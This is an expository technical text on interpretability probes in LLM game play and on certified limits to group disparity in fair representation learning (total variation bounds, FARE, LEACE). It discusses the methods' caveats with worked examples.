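### Knowing the opponent

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three open models in games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose action A or B every round. The prompt lists the payoffs and all past moves, but not how often the opponent tends to play each action. Linear probes estimated this tendency more accurately than the models did when asked.

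The researchers calculated what each model would have earned by always choosing the best action against the decoded tendency. This would have improved its expected payoff in about 95 percent of games. A model loses a little whenever it gives the worse action any probability, so that count includes tiny improvements, and the size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34.4 percent of the gap between random and optimal play, and acting on the decoded tendency would have closed 96.2 percent of the rest.

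Sobotka and colleagues correctly point out that this comparison shows only that the available information supports better play, so it doesn't require the model to use the probe's direction. The model may have inferred little of that information itself, because a linear predictor given the move history directly estimated the opponent's tendency nearly as well as the probe did. For this game, then, the main finding is that the models played worse than the information in the prompt allowed.

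Also, not all of these losses involve beliefs about the opponent. In the paper's sample prompt, action A gives the model 4.2 or 4.4 points, depending on the opponent's move, and action B gives it 9.6 or 7.9. Action B is better whatever the opponent does. If the payoffs are independent random numbers, one action is better against both opposing moves in half of all games. A model that picks the wrong action in those games has failed to compare payoffs, and a better belief about the opponent wouldn't help.

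One cause of the losses, unrelated to either of these, is a preference for the label A. When the best action against the decoded tendency was labeled A, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9. When it was labeled B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. After the researchers swapped the labels, the models still favored the action labeled A. Like the third robot in the corridor, the models have a bias that their representation of the situation would not reveal.

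In this game, steering along the probe's direction moved the models' play towards the intended belief in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance, so the decoded information has some influence. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt changed the models' actions more, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. The gap also depends on the model. For the newer GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

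Good play doesn't require a decodable belief either. In another experiment, the opponent was one of two types, and the researchers made the type progressively harder to infer. The larger models chose the best action most often in the hardest version, where probes decoded the opponent's type least accurately. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on the past moves and the payoffs, without working out the type.

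### Paper losses and real ones

People tend to take more risk while they are losing money on an open investment and less after they have sold and the loss is final. Economists call this the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for it in language models in *Representation Without Control* and tested whether a representation of "open" versus "closed" affects how much risk a model takes.

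They computed the difference between the average activations on closed and open cases in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The closed case lay further along this direction in 91.1 percent of new pairs, and in 80.6 percent of the pairs that asked for a bet or an investment. They then steered the model along the direction while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change in both wager and risk level was zero at every steering strength. The average wager rose slightly whether they steered towards "closed" or "open", which is hard to reconcile with the direction controlling risk. Pairs that differed more along the direction didn't differ more in wager (correlation 0.07).

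However, there may have been no effect for the direction to produce. Across the 25 models in the behavioural part of the study, responses to gains and losses didn't follow the human pattern, and realized losses raised wagers instead of lowering them. The steering may also have been too weak to change how Gemma treats the distinction. When the researchers asked Gemma directly whether a case was open or closed, steering raised the share of "closed" answers only from 14 to 20 percent. Some of those prompts repeated the instructions by mistake, and Gemma was barely better than chance at the question even without steering. Walsh and Barkett tested one layer of one model and claim their null result only for that setup.

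### Why decoding was enough in the games

In Othello, researchers decoded everything that the correct output depends on, and in Sokoban they decoded the agent's plan. In the language-model agents, they mostly decoded the agent's position or the opponent's tendencies, but the move also depended on a goal, a comparison of the options, and habits such as preferring the letter A. Luo and colleagues decoded the value of each move, which is closer to a decision, but they chose the standard for judging that value, and the models need not follow it.

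How well a decoded state predicts an action also depends on the agent's competence. Anyone who knows the rules can predict Othello-GPT's legal moves from its decoded board because the model almost never makes a mistake. The same method would often fail for an agent that chooses the best move in only half of all states, however accurate its map. Training may matter as well. Othello-GPT and the Sokoban agent trained on millions of examples of a single task, so their later layers had ample opportunity to adapt to what the earlier ones computed, whereas the language models mostly had only a prompt describing the task. If this explains the difference, training a language model on a task should bring its actions closer to what probes can read. The state-tracking experiment by Shih and colleagues is some evidence for this. Probes could read the relevant bit in all three versions of the model, but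 only the version that had learned to write out each state used that bit in its computation.

But some edits were more thorough than others. Li and colleagues repeated theirs in every later layer, and Bush and colleagues repeated theirs at every step, so the original information had little chance to return. Walsh and Barkett edited one layer at one position, and Okcu and colleagues edited a short stretch at the end of a long text. None of these studies changed a language-model agent's decoded position wherever the model might read it and then checked whether its next move fit the new position. Until someone does this, we can't tell how much of the contrast is due to the agents and how much is due to the experiments.

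## Representations with group information removed: limits that hold for every classifier

Information missing from a representation supports a much firmer conclusion than a decoded map, which often wasn't enough to predict an agent's next move. If an encoder gives men and women the same distribution of representations z, then every classifier that uses only z accepts the same share of each group. This holds whether the classifier is a single linear layer or a large network, even if the developer is trying to discriminate.

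Fair representation learning is the attempt to build such encoders. An organisation that holds personal data releases z instead of the raw data, and others train heads on z, often for tasks the organisation can't foresee. Some information about group usually remains in z, so the organisation needs to know how unequal a future head's decisions could be.

### The largest gap any head can produce

Let the gap be the difference between the shares of two groups that a head accepts. Suppose an encoder has only four possible outputs, and the two groups receive them at these rates:

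| Output z | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 34% | +6 |
| 2 | 30% | 26% | +4 |
| 3 | 20% | 25% | −5 |
| 4 | 10% | 15% | −5 |

A yes-or-no head accepts some outputs and rejects the rest, so its gap is the sum of the differences for the outputs it accepts. A head that accepts only output 1 has a gap of 6 points, and one that accepts outputs 1 and 4 has a gap of 1. The gap is largest when the head accepts exactly the outputs with positive differences, which here are outputs 1 and 2. That head admits 70 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B, so no head can have a gap above 10 points.

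This maximum is the total variation distance between the two distributions,

TV = ½ Σ |p_A(z) − p_B(z)|,

where p_A(z) and p_B(z) are the shares of each group with output z. A head that decides partly at random can't exceed it, because its gap is an average over heads that don't. If z varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum and the argument is the same.

The bound is also a statement about prediction. We can treat any head as a guesser that guesses "A" when it accepts and "B" when it rejects. If it accepts a share a of group A and b of group B, it guesses right for a of group A and 1 − b of group B. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is (a + 1 − b)/2, so

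a − b = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

In the example, the best guesser is right for 70 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, so its balanced accuracy is 0.55. This gives the same limit of 0.10.

An auditor who could establish that figure could bound the gap without seeing the head. But the bound is only an upper limit. If the best balanced accuracy is 0.9, some head has a gap of 0.8, though the head in use may have a far smaller one.

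### Why a failed probe isn't enough

The bound requires the balanced accuracy of the best possible guesser, which a trained probe may not match. If a probe reaches 0.55, the auditor knows only that some head has a gap of at least 0.10, and a better probe might reveal a much larger gap.

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, show how large the difference can be. They trained encoders by two adversarial methods, in which a network called the auditor tries to guess the group from z. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier to guess the group. One dataset consisted of points on two rolled-up sheets, one for each group. The other consisted of simple images, with the shape serving as the group. The table gives median gaps over 100 runs.

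| Data | Training method | Gap found by the auditor | Gap found by the new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheets | Adversarial, cross-entropy loss | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Sheets | Adversarial, group loss | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Sheets | Added noise | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Shapes | Adversarial, cross-entropy loss | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Shapes | Adversarial, group loss | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Shapes | Added noise | 0.14 | 0.20 |

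Under adversarial training, the auditing networks detected almost no gap because the encoder had adapted to those particular networks. The representation still contained group information that a different classifier could detect.

### What a finite sample can certify

Even an ideal auditor has only a sample of people. Suppose an encoder has K equally common outputs, and everyone with a given output belongs to the same group. Then z determines the group, so some head has a gap of 1. But the auditor can learn which group goes with an output only if that output appears in the sample. With n people in the sample, the chance that the next person has an output the auditor has never seen is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. For a sample of 10,000, this chance is practically zero if K is 100, 37 percent if K is 10,000, and 99 percent if K is a million.

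Gitiaux and Rangwala show more generally that a finite sample can certify the gap for every possible data distribution if the chi-squared mutual information between the input and z is finite. This quantity measures how far the distribution of z for a single input typically is from the overall distribution of z. For an encoder without randomness and with K outputs, it equals K − 1. They prove that the condition is also necessary for encoders without randomness and conjecture that it is for the rest. An ordinary neural encoder that gives every input its own z fails the condition, so no finite sample can certify its gap without assumptions about the data.

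They propose adding random noise to z. If no z is longer than r and the noise has standard deviation σ, the auditor's expected error is at most

2 × exp(r²/2σ²) × (1/√n_A + 1/√n_B),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people sampled from each group. With 10,000 people from each group, this is about 0.07 if r equals σ. If r is three times σ, it is 3.6, which is useless because a gap can't exceed 1. The formula therefore promises little unless the noise is about as large as the signal.

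In the experiments, noise brought the auditor's figure much closer to the figure for a new classifier. The new classifier's figure was still higher by 0.05 or 0.06, so the auditor's figures were good estimates but not strict upper limits. On the sheets, noise also made the original data much harder to reconstruct from z.

### An encoder with few outputs

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by limiting the number of outputs the encoder can produce. The encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people into cells by a series of questions and gives everyone in a cell the same z. In a tree with six cells for US census data, one cell contained people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. Training favours cells whose members share a label but come from both groups.

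They compute an upper limit on the gap as follows:

1. Count the members of each group in each cell, using people whose data did not shape the tree. Replace each group's share with an upper confidence limit. If 60 of 100 people in a cell belong to group A, for example, the true share could plausibly be 70 percent.
2. From these limits, calculate the most that the best guesser could achieve in each cell.
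3. Average over the cells, weighted by how common each one is in a further set of data, and add an allowance for sampling error. The result, S, is an upper limit on the best guesser's balanced accuracy.
4. The certificate is 2S − 1.

With 95 percent confidence, no head of any kind that uses only z can exceed this figure.

The researchers tested the method on health records of about 218,000 people, predicting a score for serious illness and comparing people above and below the age of 60. One head was right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Its gap was 26.2 points, and the certificate was 39.1. The researchers then trained 24 more heads of various kinds on the same representation, half to be accurate and half to make the gap as large as possible, and all of their gaps stayed below 39.1 points.

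A limit of 39 points still permits a great deal of inequality. A separate test shows what lower limits cost:

| Training priority | Cells allowed | Accuracy | Measured gap (points) | Certified limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 8 | 77.3% | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Balance | 20 | 80.3% | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 5.8 | 30.3 |

Here, reducing the limit from 30 points to 4 lowered accuracy by about four points. The limit can also be far above the gap of any ordinary classifier. On another task with the health records, one classifier had a gap of at most 5 points, but the certified limit for its representation was 57, because the limit must also hold for a classifier built to separate the groups.

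A developer may prefer to set the limit in advance. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) describes an algorithm that takes a limit and a confidence level, then either returns an encoder, which can be neural, or reports that it found no solution. The algorithm's test puts an upper bound on the mutual information between z and the group, which in turn limits the gap.

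Both steps overestimate the risk, so the combined test is too strict. When the researchers allowed a gap of 20 points on an income dataset, the mutual information had to stay below 0.0044. The actual gap stayed near zero, and the heads predicted income relatively poorly. For a smaller target gap of 8 points, the researchers raised the threshold to 0.32 and got better predictions. The gap exceeded 8 points in no more than 10 percent of their test runs, but the looser threshold no longer guarantees that limit.

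### Equal averages are a weaker condition

Linear erasure methods aim to give the groups the same average z, but not the same distribution of z. When the averages match, every linear head gives both groups the same average score, as with the chest X-ray embeddings. If the averages differ, a head whose weights are the difference between them gives the groups different average scores.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that equal averages are also exactly what it takes to defeat linear probes in the usual sense. No linear probe can then achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess, for logistic loss or any other convex loss. The method makes the averages equal by computing

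z − W⁺PW(z − μ).

Here μ is the overall average of z, W whitens the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions that correlate with the group, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. With two groups there is only one such direction to remove, whereas iterative nullspace projection may remove hundreds.

Among all linear edits that give each group the same average z, *LEACE* changes z the least. Suppose the first number in z is a, which is +1 or −1 at random, and the second is a + g, where g is the group, also +1 or −1 and independent of a. Setting the second number to 0 removes the group information but changes z by an average squared distance of 2. *LEACE* replaces a + g with a, which also removes the group information and changes z by an average squared distance of only 1.

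Equal averages don't guarantee equal acceptance rates. Suppose z is a number that is always 0 in group A, and −2 or +2 equally often in group B. Both averages are 0, so the method changes nothing. But a linear head that accepts anyone with z above 1 accepts half of group B and nobody in group A. The paper describes its condition as equivalent to statistical parity for linear heads, where parity means equal average scores before the system compares each score with a threshold.

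With the same z, a nonlinear head that accepts anyone with z² above 1 accepts all of group B and none of group A, the largest possible gap in acceptance rates. A linear head that chooses among three classes can also separate the groups here, by assigning low, middle and high values of z to different classes. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) warns about such heads in general.

Real representations can also retain group information after linear erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA face photographs. On the data used to fit the erasure, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theory requires. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55, because the groups' mean representations were no longer exactly equal, and small neural networks averaged 0.86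 to 0.90. Race could also still be predicted from chest X-ray embeddings after linear erasure.

Even a linear classifier may bring back some of the inequality if a developer refits it. In a test on predicting professions from biographies, erasing gender from BERT's representation reduced the typical difference in recall between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised its accuracy from 77.3 to 78.1 percent, but also raised the difference in recall to 0.158.

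### What a certificate doesn't cover

A limit based on total variation distance holds even for nonlinear heads, as long as their only input is the representation z that the auditor measured. Fine-tuning the encoder changes z, so the limit is no longer guaranteed.

The limit also fails if the head receives another input. Suppose half of each group answers "yes" to some question, and z is 1 for people in group A who answer "yes" and people in group B who answer "no", and 0 for everyone else. Neither z nor the answer carries any information about group by itself, but together they reveal it exactly. An auditor who checked the two inputs separately would find nothing wrong. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove the related result that adding the same feature can make one set of features fairer and another less fair.

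The certificate also depends on the population. Lechner and colleagues prove that a head is guaranteed to have a small gap in every population only if it gives everyone the same decision. Any other head accepts at least one kind of person and rejects at least one other, so we can find a kind in one group that it accepts and a kind in the other group that it rejects. In a population made up only of those two kinds, the head's gap is 100 points.

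Real populations rarely change that much, but the applicants at one bank branch may differ from those at another. The limit can fail if there is a change in who applies from each group. A change in the groups' relative sizes alone does not affect it, because the limit compares shares within each group.

Equal acceptance rates are only one measure of fairness. Another, equalized odds, requires equal error rates across groups, so that, for example, qualified people in both groups have the same chance of acceptance. Jovanović and colleagues can certify this too, by running their procedure separately for each true label. This requires the task's labels, so the certificate no longer covers tasks that haven't been specified yet.

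Lechner and colleagues prove that, for two different tasks in the same population, no representation can allow accurate predictions on both and also guarantee equalized odds on both for every classifier that uses it, unless the groups have equal success rates in each task. Suppose a representation lets a classifier predict loan repayment without error in either group. Among people who would complete a training course, 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B would also repay a loan. If someone uses the same classifier for course admissions, it accepts 60 percent of the suitable candidates in group A but only 40 percent in group B. The representation can't prevent this without making loan predictions worse. *Fair Representation* (2021) finds that a representation can satisfy seven fairness measures exactly, but only in the special case where the known conflicts between such measures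 disappear.

### The cost in accuracy

When two groups qualify at different rates, a head must make errors if its acceptance rates differ by less than the qualification rates do. In each group, the share that the head accepts can differ from the share that qualifies by at most the head's error rate in that group. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least the difference in qualification rates minus the gap in acceptance rates. If 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B qualify, and the gap is at most 10 points, the error rates must add up to at least 10 points, such as 5 percent in each group. In this case, a certificate that limits every head to a 10-point gap also rules out a perfectly accurate head.

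Linear erasure can worsen predictions in a similar way. In a study of 19,237 chest X-rays, He and colleagues erased information about chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a pneumothorax (air around the lung). A pneumothorax was visible in about 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without. As with heart failure and fluid in the lungs, the two groups have equal averages after erasure, so a linear pneumothorax detector can't give images with a tube higher scores on average. To keep the average scores equal, it has to score images with a tube lower than others with the same diagnosis. The linear detector's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. Equal averages don't constrain a small neural network in this way, and its AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

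He and colleagues propose a variant that equalises the averages only among images with the same diagnosis. With it, the linear detector's AUROC was 0.865. Among images with the same diagnosis, the best probes they tried could still detect a tube about as well as after ordinary erasure (0.767 compared with 0.771). The variant makes the detector more accurate, but images with and without a tube no longer get the same average score overall, as the original method guaranteed.
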